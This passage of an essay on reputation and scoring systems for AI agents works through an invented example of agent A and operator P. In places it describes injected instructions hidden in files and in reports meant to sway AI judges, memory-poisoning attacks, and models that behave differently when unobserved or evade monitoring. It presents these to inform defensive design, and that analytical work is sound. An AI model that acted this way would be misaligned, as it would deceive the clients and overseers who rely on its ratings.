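A is sometimes at fault in such a case. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to ask for clarification when a request is unclear and to refuse it when appropriate. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of orders that a worker follows without thinking. In a chain of agents with wide zones, a harmful request can pass through many agents before any of them questions it. If public records clearly showed that another company owned the website, A should have stopped.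 North could then lower A's safety score without changing its completeness score.

Sometimes an attacker, rather than the client or the operator, hides a malicious instruction in a file that A reads. If A follows the instruction, the failure comes from a weakness in A's configuration and belongs in A's record. P deserves more of the blame if the same trick works again after P has learned of it.

Agents also hire other agents. A might pay one to translate the comments in a program it is auditing, and the client would never deal with the translator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent sign a report on the work it commissioned, including a quality score and the resources used, and pass it up the chain. The client would judge A on the finished audit, and A's report would update the translator's record. A could use that report to blame the translator for A's own mistakes. Tomašev and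 colleagues propose that a trusted third party certify how A monitors others, and the translator should probably have a right of reply too.

Credit can carry over in the same way, but North has to avoid double counting. A's 42 jobs belong in both A's record and P's, so if South treated the two scores as independent evidence, it would count each of those jobs twice. When P's record is used as extra evidence about A, it should cover only P's other agents.

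### Starting a new agent from its operator's record

An operator's record is most useful when its agent has no record of its own. In the invented example, P's other agents have succeeded in 170 of 200 jobs, or 85%, and P now registers a new agent for the same kind of work. North could start the new agent at Beta(1, 1), a neutral setting equivalent to one success and one failure. Or North could use P's success rate but give it the weight of only four jobs. That gives 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 successes and 0.6 failures, so the agent would start at Beta(3.4, 0.6). The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the total number of successes and failures.

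| New agent's results | Operator-based start | Neutral start |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs yet | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Two successes | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Two failures | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Three failures | 0.49 | 0.20 |

An honest newcomer benefits. If clients require a score of 0.8, it can bid for work immediately. From a neutral start, it would first need three successes in a row with clients who accept a lower score.

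The same head start from P's reputation also protects a bad agent. After failing both of its first jobs, the agent still has a score of 0.57, so a client who requires only 0.5 would hire it for a third. If it had started from neutral, one failure would have reduced its score to 0.33. Limiting the weight to four jobs keeps this protection small. If North had transferred all 200 jobs at full weight, the agent could have failed 140 times in a row before its score dropped below 0.5.

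A new agent's failures also do little harm to the record P lends it. Two failures lower P's success rate from 85% (170 of 200) to 84% (170 of 202), so the next new agent starts almost as high. Even after ten agents had each failed twice, P's success rate would be 77%. North could limit how many new agents may use P's record at once, or give a newcomer's failures extra weight in that record.

Bad records should pass to new agents too. Leibo and colleagues describe systems in which agents inherit the collective reputation of their creators, and suggest putting new agents on probation if their operator is under sanction. If P's other agents had succeeded in only 60 of 200 jobs, the newcomer would start at 0.30. P could raise that to the neutral 0.50 by hiding its connection to the newcomer. When linking is optional, operators with poor records will tend to stay anonymous, so anonymous newcomers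 should start below neutral.

A new operator has no record for its agents to draw on. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) presents RepuLink, which sets a newcomer's starting score from the reputations of those who endorse it. In its simulation, newcomers with 50 endorsers started high when most of the endorsers had good reputations and low when most had bad ones. Endorsements can help an honest new operator, but friends can trade endorsements. P's 200 jobs are harder to fake if the network has checked that they took place.

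### The objection that agents have no stable identity

All of this assumes that past conduct helps predict future conduct and that a bad score reaches someone who cares about it. Hu and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds for agents based on language models. They compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. The score is attached to a name, but a different actor may be using that name each time. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility for the actions of people with the disorder, and the actors behind an agent's name do not even share a body.

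Their argument begins with eight things that a reputation system needs:

- persistent identity, so that old ratings apply to the party that clients meet today
- behavioural continuity, so that past behaviour predicts future behaviour
- iteration, meaning that the same parties expect to deal again
- memory of past dealings, both in the party and in the community
- observability, so that others can see or reliably learn what the party did
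- sanction sensitivity, meaning that a bad reputation hurts
- costly identity, so that a party cannot cheaply start again
- social learning, so that others see a punishment and behave better

They argue that, for people, all eight depend on having a body that persists, can suffer, and is hard to copy. They identify four features of agents that undermine these conditions.

First, an agent has no fixed boundary. Its operator can replace every part of it and keep the name, so the ratings attach only to the name. Hu and colleagues note that ERC-8004 ties an agent's identity to a wallet address and lets the operator change everything behind that address.

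An agent's character is also easy to change. In one study, assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Characters can also drift during ordinary conversations, and some models have behaved well under evaluation but differently when they seemed unmonitored. A good record for such a model would be misleading as well as imprecise.

An agent's memory can be separated from its model. The model's weights do not change while it is in use, so a bad rating does not train it. Operators can delete or edit the notes the agent keeps, and attackers can add to them. One attack planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate. An agent might write an apology after reading that it was punished, but it would lose the lesson when its context was reset.

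Finally, agents are easy to copy. An operator can replace a banned agent with an identical one in seconds. Someone else can imitate a trusted agent by querying it many times, then run the imitation under another name.

Hu and colleagues argue that these features together make reputation "structurally inapplicable" to such agents, and even harmful. People would give riskier work to highly rated agents, and blame would move from operators, whom regulators can reach, to a score for which nobody is responsible.

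One proposal would replace reputation with a "harness" of technical constraints. It would cryptographically bind an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. Software would compare the agent's actions with its declared behaviour in real time and restrict, isolate or shut down an agent that deviated. Its proponents acknowledge that they have not settled how small a change should trigger a new evaluation, and that agents may learn to evade the monitoring.

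They also answer several objections. Companies have reputations without bodies, but shareholders, executives and employees suffer when a company does badly. Better training may make a model's character more stable, but only for one configuration. Future models that learn continually might remember a punishment, but their behaviour would also keep shifting. Human identity changes too, but nobody can copy a person or restore them to an earlier state.

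### Scores tied to a version

The most direct response is to rate each version of the agent separately, so that a changed agent doesn't keep its old score. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), when a provider changes the system behind an agent, the agent's earlier evidence expires and the agent has to pass validation again. Evidence also loses value after a set time, even if nobody reports a change.

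Fixed weights make an agent's behaviour easier to predict within one version, although Hu and colleagues count them against agents. A model that doesn't learn from its jobs has the same weights at its hundredth job as at its first, while a human contractor may get tired, bored or greedy. Hu and colleagues themselves say that continual learning would make behaviour less stable. They also accept that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated language-model agents, succeeded, and attribute this to persistent identities, stable configurations and the absence of attackers. Enforcing versions across a network is an attempt to create the first two conditions.

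Their harness is much like this reply, since it includes a reputation that resets when the configuration changes. The objection is therefore strongest against scores attached only to a name, as in ERC-8004, and much weaker against scores for a verified version. A harness also can't fully replace reputation, because monitoring would not reveal a flaw that A missed. South would still want to know how A's earlier audits turned out.

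Verifying the version is the hard part. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. They propose comparing the agent's measured behaviour with its declared configuration. In their example, an agent meant to answer within 200 milliseconds takes 220. The delay could mean a different model or just a busy server, and a careful operator could choose a replacement with similar timing. Operators who rent a model from a vendor usually can't compute its hash, because they don't have the weights. The vendor would have to sign a statement of which version it ran and announce its updates.

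Full resets are also wasteful. If adding one line to a prompt erased A's 40 translation ratings, A would never build up a record, and P would avoid making useful repairs. A partial reset keeps the old success rate but gives it less weight. Suppose P replaces A's model and North keeps a quarter of the evidence, so 36 good ratings and 4 bad ones become 9 and 1. If the new model gets only 4 of its first 10 translations right, A's success rate is 80% with the full record, 65% with a partial reset and 40% with a full reset. If it gets 9 right, the rate is 90% in all three cases, but a partial reset leaves A with twice as much evidence as a full reset.

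The right fraction depends on the change. North could run the old and new versions on the same test jobs and keep more evidence when the results are similar. North should be slower to discount bad ratings than good ones. Otherwise P could announce a trivial update to get rid of a poor record, which is a form of whitewashing.

### Sanctions that fall on the operator

A version label does not make A care about its score, but A does not need to care as long as P does. P remembers past penalties, wants future work and can repair or retire A, and other operators can learn from what happens to P. Hu and colleagues' answer about companies supports this reply, because an agent's operator also consists of people who can lose money.

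Operator sanctions also make abandoning an identity less attractive, provided that the network has verified who the operator is. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of agent markets, compares keeping an identity after misconduct with returning under a new one. An agent that keeps its identity gets a worse score but may retain the length of its record, while switching erases both the score and the length. A long record is therefore worth keeping if clients value it, but an agent with a short record loses very little by switching.

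The table shows how far version-bound scores, partial resets and operator sanctions restore the eight preconditions.

| Precondition | What restores it | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | verified versions and operators | false version labels, unannounced vendor updates |
| Behavioural continuity | version-bound scores, partial resets | altered memory, drift, deliberate deception |
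| Iteration | a lasting operator identity | operators about to leave the market |
| Memory | the network's records and the operator's own memory | the agent itself may learn nothing |
| Observability | none of the three | errors and misconduct that nobody notices |
| Sanction sensitivity | penalties for the operator | agents without an operator |
| Costly identity | verified operators | rented or stolen identities |
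| Social learning | operators who see others penalised | agents without an operator |

Much of this depends on there being an operator who can be found and who controls the agent. Hu and colleagues agree that today's hosted services usually have one, but expect this to become less common. As agents hire other agents, the person at the top of the chain may take the blame for decisions they neither understood nor controlled. Eventually, some agents may have no operator. Hu and colleagues point to blockchain agents that already control their own wallets, but do not estimate how common they are.

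Leibo and colleagues share this concern. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner dies, so they doubt that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor will be enough. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court or network could similarly cancel an agent's registration or seize money set aside in advance for damages. The money would compensate victims even if the agent did not care about losing it. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make it too expensive to create fake identities in bulk, but they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation.

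A network can still choose which kinds of agents it admits. South could require agents doing security audits to have a verified operator, and let other agents do small jobs backed by a deposit. That would not control ownerless agents elsewhere on the internet, but it would keep them away from the work where South most needs someone to hold responsible.

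## Collecting ratings that reflect real interactions

Verifying P establishes who is responsible for A's work, but not whether the ratings in A's record describe real jobs. On 30 January 2026, the day after ERC-8004 went live, someone gave agent 14645 a score of 80. The record, shown in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), includes a comment praising the way "they've standardized agent interactions" but no mention of a job, payment or quality. Xiong and colleagues found neither proof of payment nor a link to a task in at least 98.7% of the ERC-8004 feedback on each of three blockchains.

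### From a job to a signed record

Suppose one of A's two audit clients on North is a shop that wants its booking program checked for security flaws. Before A starts, A and the shop sign a short job description that specifies the exact code to check, the price and what A may access. A delivers a signed report, the shop pays, someone checks the result, and the shop signs a rating that refers to the job description.

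North could accept ratings only from clients with a signed job. In an earlier draft of ERC-8004, published by Ethereum, an agent accepting a task was also expected to sign an authorisation letting the client leave feedback. An agent could block feedback by refusing to sign for a client who seemed likely to complain. The deployed version doesn't require this authorisation, so anyone except the agent's owner and its authorised managers can rate the agent. If North grants the right to rate as soon as both parties sign the job, neither party can withhold it.

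In the invented example, North kept only the word "good". A fuller record of the same audit might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Job | number of the signed job description | ties the rating to one job and stops the shop rating it twice |
| Agent | A, version 3, run by P | credits the right configuration and operator |
| Rater | the shop, as paying client | shows who judged and what interest they had |
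| Context | security audit | keeps the rating apart from translations |
| Score | staying in scope: 1.0, on a scale of 0 to 1, higher is better | lets others read the number correctly |
| Check | shop compared A's actions with its access logs | shows how strong the evidence is |
| Evidence | locations and hashes of the code, report and logs | lets a reviewer repeat the check |
| Payment | receipt number | shows that money changed hands |
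| Times | job finished 3 March, rated 5 March | lets the network discount old ratings |
| Status | active, disputed, withdrawn or replaced | preserves the rating's history |
| Signatures | the shop, A and North | shows who submitted what |

It is easy to forget to specify a rating's scale. Xiong and colleagues found that 19 ERC-8004 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4 and a mean of about 37, apparently because some clients scored out of 5 and others out of 100. They recommend a shared list that defines each tag's scale, with software that rejects values outside that scale.

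Hashes and signatures can show that a record hasn't been altered, but not that it is accurate. If an agent signs a false report, the signature only proves that the report came from that agent. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents sign their prompts, responses, tool calls and results. The system combines the hashes of 128 records into a single hash and stores only that hash on a blockchain. Someone can then confirm that a particular record is unaltered by using seven other hashes, without seeing the other records. The system also penalises agents for failing to submit records. Without that penalty, an operator could improve an agent's reputation by leaving out its failures.

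### What each kind of evidence proves

The "check" and "payment" fields determine how much weight a rating deserves. The table compares five common kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | How someone could fake or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | what A says it did | A claims checks it never ran |
| Counterparty rating | what the other party says about the job | a friend invents a job, or a rival lies |
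| Automated test | the work passed a particular test | P tunes A to pass a test it knows in advance |
| Payment-backed rating | money moved and the payer gave an opinion | P hires A through a second account and gets the money back |
| Expert review | a qualified person examined the work | P bribes the expert or picks a lenient one |

This order is only a rough guide, because payment is evidence that a job took place and a test is evidence of its quality. The shop's payment makes it more believable that A audited the booking program, but the shop still can't judge whether A found every flaw. North should therefore record payments and test results separately.

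Chishti and colleagues rank only methods of checking quality. They place static analysis, which examines code without running it, below automated tests, and both below an expert who tries to break the work. They don't say how much stronger each method is, but suggest finding out by observing how well each one works when agents repeatedly try to beat it. Cairn, the rating service for agents' tools, lets raters set the weight themselves, with 1.0 for having used something and 0.5 for having only inspected it. A dishonest rater could claim 1.0, so North would do better to calculate the weight from the attached evidence.

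Expert review is expensive, but North doesn't need it for every job. If A cut corners in 20 audits and experts reviewed a random tenth of all audits, the chance of reviewing at least one of those 20 would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, about 88%. North should also choose the experts at random, as Chishti and colleagues recommend, so that P can't arrange a favourable review in advance.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for hiring agents, holds the client's payment in escrow until a named evaluator accepts or rejects the work. The evaluator can attach a reason, which a reputation system can then use. But if P secretly controlled the client, the agent and the evaluator, P could produce a flawless record and lose only the transaction fees.

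A comment in the forum discussion *ERC-8004* lists other ways to release the money: a vote, a trusted third party that runs the job again, proof from secure hardware that the job ran, or automatic release unless the client objects in time. Automatic release takes little effort, but it treats a silent client as satisfied. The shop might discover a missed flaw only months later, so North should record "no objection" separately from "good".

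### Disputes and withdrawals

Suppose an attacker breaks into the booking program five months after the audit. The shop wants to change its rating, but P claims that the flaw wasn't there when A did the audit. The hash of the audited code can settle this because it identifies the exact version A examined. Deciding whether a competent auditor should have found the flaw is harder and requires an expert.

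In Hu, Wang and colleagues' system, software handles disputes by retrieving the signed records and checking them against a list of rules, such as bans on unauthorised tools and contradictory messages. A program on the blockchain then records the verdict and applies any penalty. This works better for clear violations, such as an agent reading a forbidden database, than for arguments about competence.

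A client may also want to withdraw a rating. ERC-8004 marks a withdrawn rating but never deletes it, and lets anyone attach a reply to a rating, such as proof of a refund. Keeping the original visible is sensible because an operator can pressure a client to withdraw a complaint. On eBay, buyer and seller could agree to cancel their ratings of each other. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) reports that sellers who answered a bad rating with one of their own were more likely to get such an agreement, which gave them a reason to retaliate. North could limit this pressure by publishing how many of an agent's ratings clients had withdrawn, and by linking each corrected rating to the one it replaces.

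### Why raters stay silent, inflate and retaliate

Clients may fill in even a well-designed record dishonestly, or not at all. A rating takes effort and mostly benefits other people, so a selfish client has little reason to leave one. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined 36,233 eBay sales from early 1999, when buyers and sellers could rate each other. Buyers rated a surprisingly high 51.7% of the sales, but nearly all their ratings were positive, as in the eBay figures that Dellarocas reports.

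Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest that many traders followed a social convention of praising good service and saying nothing about bad service. Traders also returned favours. Buyers left a neutral or negative rating in 0.07% of sales when a satisfied seller had rated first, compared with 0.81% when a satisfied seller waited or never rated. Early praise may have discouraged complaints, but sellers who rate promptly may also be better at their job.

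Even these ratings helped predict later ones. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated the chance of a neutral or negative rating at 1.91% for a new seller, 0.18% for one with 100 positive ratings, and 0.53% for one with 100 positive ratings and three negative ones. eBay's main score subtracted negatives from positives, so the last two sellers would have scored 100 and 97. A network should show complaints separately, because a few can matter a great deal when most unhappy clients say nothing.

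Bolton and colleagues found stronger evidence of retaliation in about 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007. When a buyer rated a seller negatively, the seller rated the buyer negatively 46.8% of the time. Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left ratings, but the threat of it could keep many more buyers from leaving a rating. Bolton and colleagues cite Dellarocas and Wood's estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of sales, though this depends on assumptions about people who left no rating.

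In spring 2007 eBay added a second set of ratings that only buyers could give. Buyers scored the item's description, the seller's communication, delivery speed and shipping charges from 1 to 5. Sellers saw only averages, and only after receiving at least ten ratings. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest average score still left a positive public rating, apparently to avoid retaliation. Sellers retaliated against only 0.4% of these buyers. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving neutral or negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers who had been rated worse than others before the change tended to get better ratings afterwards, though their ratings were still lower than other sellers'.

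Another remedy is to hide both ratings until both parties have submitted theirs or a deadline has passed. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched to this method in 2005. The correlation between the two parties' ratings then fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests that fewer ratings were given to reward or retaliate for the other party's rating. Programmers also received fewer ratings after the change. A party who expects a bad rating can delay its publication until the deadline by not submitting their own.

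Before eBay chose its new rules, Bolton and colleagues compared the two remedies in a laboratory market. Under the old rules, traders achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding ratings that only buyers could give increased the gains by 27%, while hiding ratings increased them by 16%, a difference small enough to be chance. Buyers had no way to cheat in the experiment, so it is weak evidence about markets where clients also misbehave. North would still need a way for A to report the malicious client from the previous section, preferably through a complaint with evidence rather than a return rating.

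It is also harder to keep clients anonymous when an agent has few of them. If A's two audits both scored 1.0 and a third lowered the published average to 0.8, P could calculate that the third client gave 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 1.0 = 0.4. Waiting for ten ratings, as eBay did, would protect the client but leave South with no audit score. North could release scores in batches, or let South see the individual ratings if South agrees not to pass them to P.

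### Paying raters with peer prediction

A network can pay clients or hired reviewers to submit ratings, but a flat fee rewards careless ratings as much as honest ones. With peer prediction, the network instead pays raters according to how well their report predicts another rater's report on the same job, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

In an invented example, North asks two reviewers to rate each audit as good or bad. Past ratings show that when the first reviewer says "good", the second says "good" 90% of the time. When the first says "bad", the second still says "good" 60% of the time, since most audits are good and bad ones are easy to miss. North uses the first reviewer's report to forecast the second's, and pays the first reviewer

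1 − (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the second reviewer says "good" and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the first reviewer thinks that an audit is bad. An honest report leads to a forecast of 0.6 and an expected payment of 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. Falsely reporting "good" leads to a forecast of 0.9 and an expected payment of 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.67. The reviewer therefore expects to earn more by being honest, even though the second reviewer will probably say "good". If North instead paid 1 for agreement, the reviewer would expect 0.4 for honesty and 0.6 for lying.

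This works only if the second reviewer is honest. If both reviewers agree to call every audit good, each forecast is 0.9, each outcome is 1, and they earn 0.99 every time, while honest reviewers would earn 0.89 on average. To make collusion harder, North could pair strangers at random and sometimes compare a report with an expert's verdict instead of another reviewer's.

Outside incentives can also outweigh the payment. In the example, honesty is worth only 0.09 more than lying, so if the maximum payment were $10, a $1 bribe would be enough to change the report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a peer-prediction scheme in 2005 in which no rater could gain by being the only one to lie, but Bolton and colleagues point out that it did not account for retaliation.

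*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts the idea to evaluate and train language models. One model estimates how likely a second model's answer is, both before and after seeing a third model's answer. The third model scores log(probability after) − log(probability before). If its answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, it scores log 2, or about 0.69. This could mislead a reputation system, because copies of one model may make the same mistakes and so predict each other's wrong answers well without agreeing to lie.

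### AI models as raters

An AI model can rate every job, including those that people wouldn't bother to rate. Chard and colleagues built an add-on for the coding assistant Claude Code that gives a small model each tool call and part of its result. The model fills in a rating, and software checks the rating's format before sending it to Cairn.

Such models' ratings reflect more than the quality of the work. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents wrote tasks, answered them and rated each other's answers. Their ratings matched known accuracy well on two standard tests, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics. But scores also depended on whether the judge could see who wrote an answer, where the answer appeared, whether the judge was rating itself, and how strict the judge was. North could hide names, shuffle the order, exclude self-ratings and adjust for strictness. However, a security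 audit, unlike those tests, usually has no known answers.

Cairn's field study on Moltbook used an AI judge on a larger scale. Gemma-4-31B gave 14,966 ratings to comments by 5,000 agents, and about 73% of the agents had an average rating above 0.65 out of 1. These averages barely correlated with the agents' upvotes (0.03) or with karma (0.02), Moltbook's running reputation score. Median karma was 117 for agents with low average ratings and 116 for those with high ones.

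Chard and colleagues conclude that karma measures popularity and gives almost no information about the trustworthiness their judge observed. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) instead treats karma as a good sign of trust, because it correlates with follower counts at 0.43. That is weak support, since an entertaining but unreliable agent could collect both. Votes on comments may also be too rare to measure anything. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 97.3% of 6.7 million Moltbook comments had no upvotes, so even a perfect judge's quality ratings might correlate only weakly with upvotes.

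To check the first judge, Chard and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet, rate 3,306 of the same comments. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. They matched almost perfectly for the best and worst comments and differed most for the middling ones, by 0.23 on average.

This makes it unlikely that the first judge was scoring at random, but it doesn't show that either judge was right. Both models might favour fluent writing, for example, and so give a high score to a polished report from A that missed a serious flaw. Chard and colleagues report no human ratings of the comments, and the study covers conversation rather than paid work with a result that someone could check. A better test for North would be to have AI judges rate old audits whose missed flaws are now known, then count how many of the bad audits they caught.

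### Work that tries to instruct its judge

An AI judge has to read the work it rates, and that work may contain text written to manipulate it. A dishonest agent could end its report with a hidden line telling the judge to award full marks. Cairn's guidelines instruct the judge to score such content 0.0, and the judge flagged 18 attempts in the Moltbook study. Nobody knows how many it missed. The rule is also just another instruction to the same model, so an attack that controls the judge would also override the rule.

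A strict zero can also punish the wrong party. If A's report quoted a malicious instruction it had found in the booking program, a careless judge might penalise A for reporting it. A rival could post a malicious comment on a useful website to make it look dangerous. North could label quoted material, give the judge no tools or access to other records, and send suspected attacks to a second reviewer before they affect anyone's score. Scores taken from logs, such as turnaround and staying in scope, avoid most of this risk because no model has to read A's report.

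## Updating scores as evidence arrives

A's clients on North gave good ratings to 36 of its 40 translations and to both of its security audits. If North published the raw share of good ratings, A would score higher for auditing (100%) than for translation (90%), despite having done only two audits. A useful score also has to reflect how many ratings A has, how old they are, and how much North trusts the raters.

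### From counts to a Beta score

Suppose A completes an audit well with some fixed probability p, which North doesn't know. Before any ratings arrive, North treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. An agent with probability p would receive a particular sequence of g good ratings and b bad ones with probability p<sup>g</sup>(1 − p)<sup>b</sup>. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, North should now believe in each value of p in proportion to that number. The result is a curve called a Beta distribution, written Beta(g + 1, b + 1), and its mean is

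(g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

For A's two good audits the curve is 3p², where the 3 makes the area under it equal to 1. Its mean is 3/4, or 0.75. Two ratings are weak evidence, though. The area to the left of p = 0.5 is 0.5³, so there is a one-in-eight chance that A fails more than half its audits. For translation the mean is 37/42, or 0.881, and the chance of a success rate below one half is practically zero.

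*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed using this formula to rate online traders. A network has to store only two counts for each score, and it can add new ratings in any order. A partly satisfied client can give a rating such as 0.7, which adds 0.7 to the good count and 0.3 to the bad one.

The extra 1 and 2 in the formula come from the prior, which is what North believed before it saw any ratings. Treating every p as equally likely gives the neutral start from the earlier example, with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one. This prior is simple but can forecast poorly. For the new eBay sellers, it would have put the chance of a neutral or negative rating at 50% instead of about 2%.

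Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, suggest starting everyone at the community's average instead. If a is that average and C is the number of jobs it should count for, the mean becomes (g + Ca) / (g + b + C). If 85% of all audits on North were good and C = 2, A's auditing mean would be (2 + 1.7)/4, or 0.925. Jøsang and Haller note that a network can also set the starting score below the average to make entry harder. P's record with other agents could also supply the starting score, as in the earlier example of a new agent.

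### Graded ratings

A Beta score has only two counts, so it can't distinguish an agent that is always mediocre from one that is excellent half the time and terrible the other half. The Dirichlet distribution extends the same idea to any number of rating levels by keeping a count for each. If R<sub>i</sub> is the number of ratings at level i, R is the total, and a<sub>i</sub> is the share expected at that level beforehand, then the forecast share is

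(R<sub>i</sub> + Ca<sub>i</sub>) / (R + C).

Jøsang and Haller compare two services with ten ratings each on a five-level scale. With C = 2 and each level equally likely at the start, the forecasts are:

| Record | Level 1 (worst) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (best) | Average, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ratings at level 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
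| Five at level 1, five at level 5 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The averages are identical, but a client who wants a payment system audited would have good reason to avoid the second service. Such a client needs the forecast for the lowest level, so North could publish it next to the average.

Jøsang and Haller keep C at 2 however many levels there are. Treating every possible set of shares as equally likely at the start would require C to equal the number of levels. On a 100-level scale, C would then be 100, and 100 identical ratings would raise the forecast for the chosen level only to about one half.

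### Cairn's scorer

Cairn, the rating service described earlier, adds decay and a measure of confidence to the Beta score. Chard and colleagues describe the calculation in full. Each score has two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. When a rating arrives Δt days after the last one, Cairn first fades the old evidence:

α ← 1 + (α − 1) × 2<sup>−Δt/3</sup>

β ← 1 + (β − 1) × 2<sup>−Δt/3</sup>

Evidence therefore loses half its weight every three days, while the prior keeps all of its weight. Cairn then adds the new rating, with score s from 0 to 1 and weight w of at most 1:

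α ← α + ws

β ← β + w(1 − s)

When someone asks for the score, Cairn fades the evidence to the present moment and calculates four values:

mean μ = α / (α + β)

amount of evidence n = (α − 1) + (β − 1)

confidence c = n / (n + 3)

composite = cμ + (1 − c) × 0.5

The 3 in the confidence formula is the shrinkage constant, which sets how strongly thin evidence pulls the composite toward 0.5. With three full-weight ratings, the composite lies halfway between the mean and 0.5. For agent A, before any decay, the results are:

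| Record | Good | Bad | Mean | Confidence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 36 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.93 | 0.854 |
| Security auditing | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| All 42 jobs pooled | 38 | 4 | 0.886 | 0.93 | 0.861 |

The pooled row doesn't show that A has only two audits on record. If South required a score of 0.8 for an audit, A would easily pass on its pooled score but clearly fail on its auditing score. The two audits even make the pooled composite slightly higher than the translation composite.

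Cairn in effect shrinks scores toward 0.5 twice, first through the prior on the mean and then through the confidence formula. A flawless agent needs three jobs to reach a mean of 0.8 but nine to reach a composite of 0.8. In return, no single rating can lower a score much. One completely negative rating of a previously unrated agent gives a mean of 1/3 but a composite of 0.458.

An unrated agent and an agent with 20 good jobs and 20 bad ones both have a composite of 0.5, but the first has a confidence of 0 and the second has a confidence of 0.93. Cairn returns the composite and the confidence when someone looks up an agent, and it recommends only agents with a confidence of at least 0.3. A's auditing record passes that test at 0.40. With a shrinkage constant of 5, which Chard and colleagues used when they simulated attacks, its confidence would be 0.29 and it would fail. The constant is a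 policy choice, and a builder should check which agents it excludes.

Cairn's confidence, n / (n + 3), depends only on the amount of evidence and isn't a probability. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) instead uses the probability that the true success rate lies within a chosen distance of the mean. With a distance of 0.1, A's confidence is 96% for translation and 34% for auditing. This measure also depends on how mixed the record is. An agent with 20 good jobs and 20 bad ones has done as many jobs as A has done translations, but its confidence is about 81% because a success rate near one half is harder to estimate precisely. A client who has to justify a decision will probably find the *TRAVOS* measure easier to explain, but Cairn's is easier to calculate and check.

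### Weighting the evidence

The weight w lets a network count strong evidence more than weak evidence. If North gave A's two audit ratings a weight of 0.5 each, because the clients couldn't judge completeness, A's auditing mean would fall from 0.75 to 0.67 and its composite from 0.60 to 0.54.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to expensive transactions, so that a seller can't build up a score through trivial ones. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good feedback, earned by rating each other and by making honest sales first. But Jøsang and Ismail allow weights of any size. If a $100,000 job counted as much as 1,000 small ones, one dishonest client could decide an agent's score. Cairn's upper limit of 1 avoids this. North could give the most valuable jobs a weight of 1 and the others less.

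### What decay does to rare and changing agents

After six days without new ratings, a three-day half-life leaves a quarter of the evidence, so A's 36 good translations and 4 bad ones count as 9 and 1. The mean falls to 10/12, or 0.833, the confidence falls to 0.77, and the composite falls from 0.854 to about 0.756. For auditing, the composite falls to 0.51 and the confidence to 0.14, well below Cairn's floor. A has done nothing wrong in those six days, but it has lost as much evidence as in the earlier example where P replaced its language model and North kept a quarter of the record.

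A client who sees only the composite can't tell this fading from a real decline. An agent that had just completed 32 of 40 jobs well would have a composite of 0.766, nearly the same as A's. North should therefore publish the mean, the confidence and the date of the last rating with every composite. A saved score does not fade, so clients also need to check for updates. Chard and colleagues advise treating a composite as true only at the time of the request, and requesting it again before acting.

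A short half-life especially penalizes agents that rarely do a given type of work. The table shows the highest composite score a flawless agent can sustain under Cairn's formula, measured just after a rating. The last column shows how soon the score reacts if an agent that does one job a week starts failing every job.

| Half-life | One flawless job a week | One flawless job a day | Weekly failures before the composite drops below 0.5 |
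|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 30 days | 0.77 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 90 days | 0.89 | 0.98 | 13 |

With a three-day half-life, an agent that did one perfect audit every week for years would never have a confidence above 0.294, so Cairn would never recommend it. With a 90-day half-life, the agent gets a high score, but it could botch 12 audits in a row before its composite fell below 0.5.

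A three-day half-life makes more sense for much of what Cairn rates. Many agents may use a popular data source every hour, and it can break overnight. Security audits are rarer, and an agent's skill at them probably changes mainly when its operator changes something. North could use a half-life of a few days for availability and several months for auditing. It could then rely on the version rules described earlier to discount old evidence when P updates A. Some decay would still be sensible for auditing, since vendors make unannounced changes to models and attackers invent methods that an old audit record doesn't cover.

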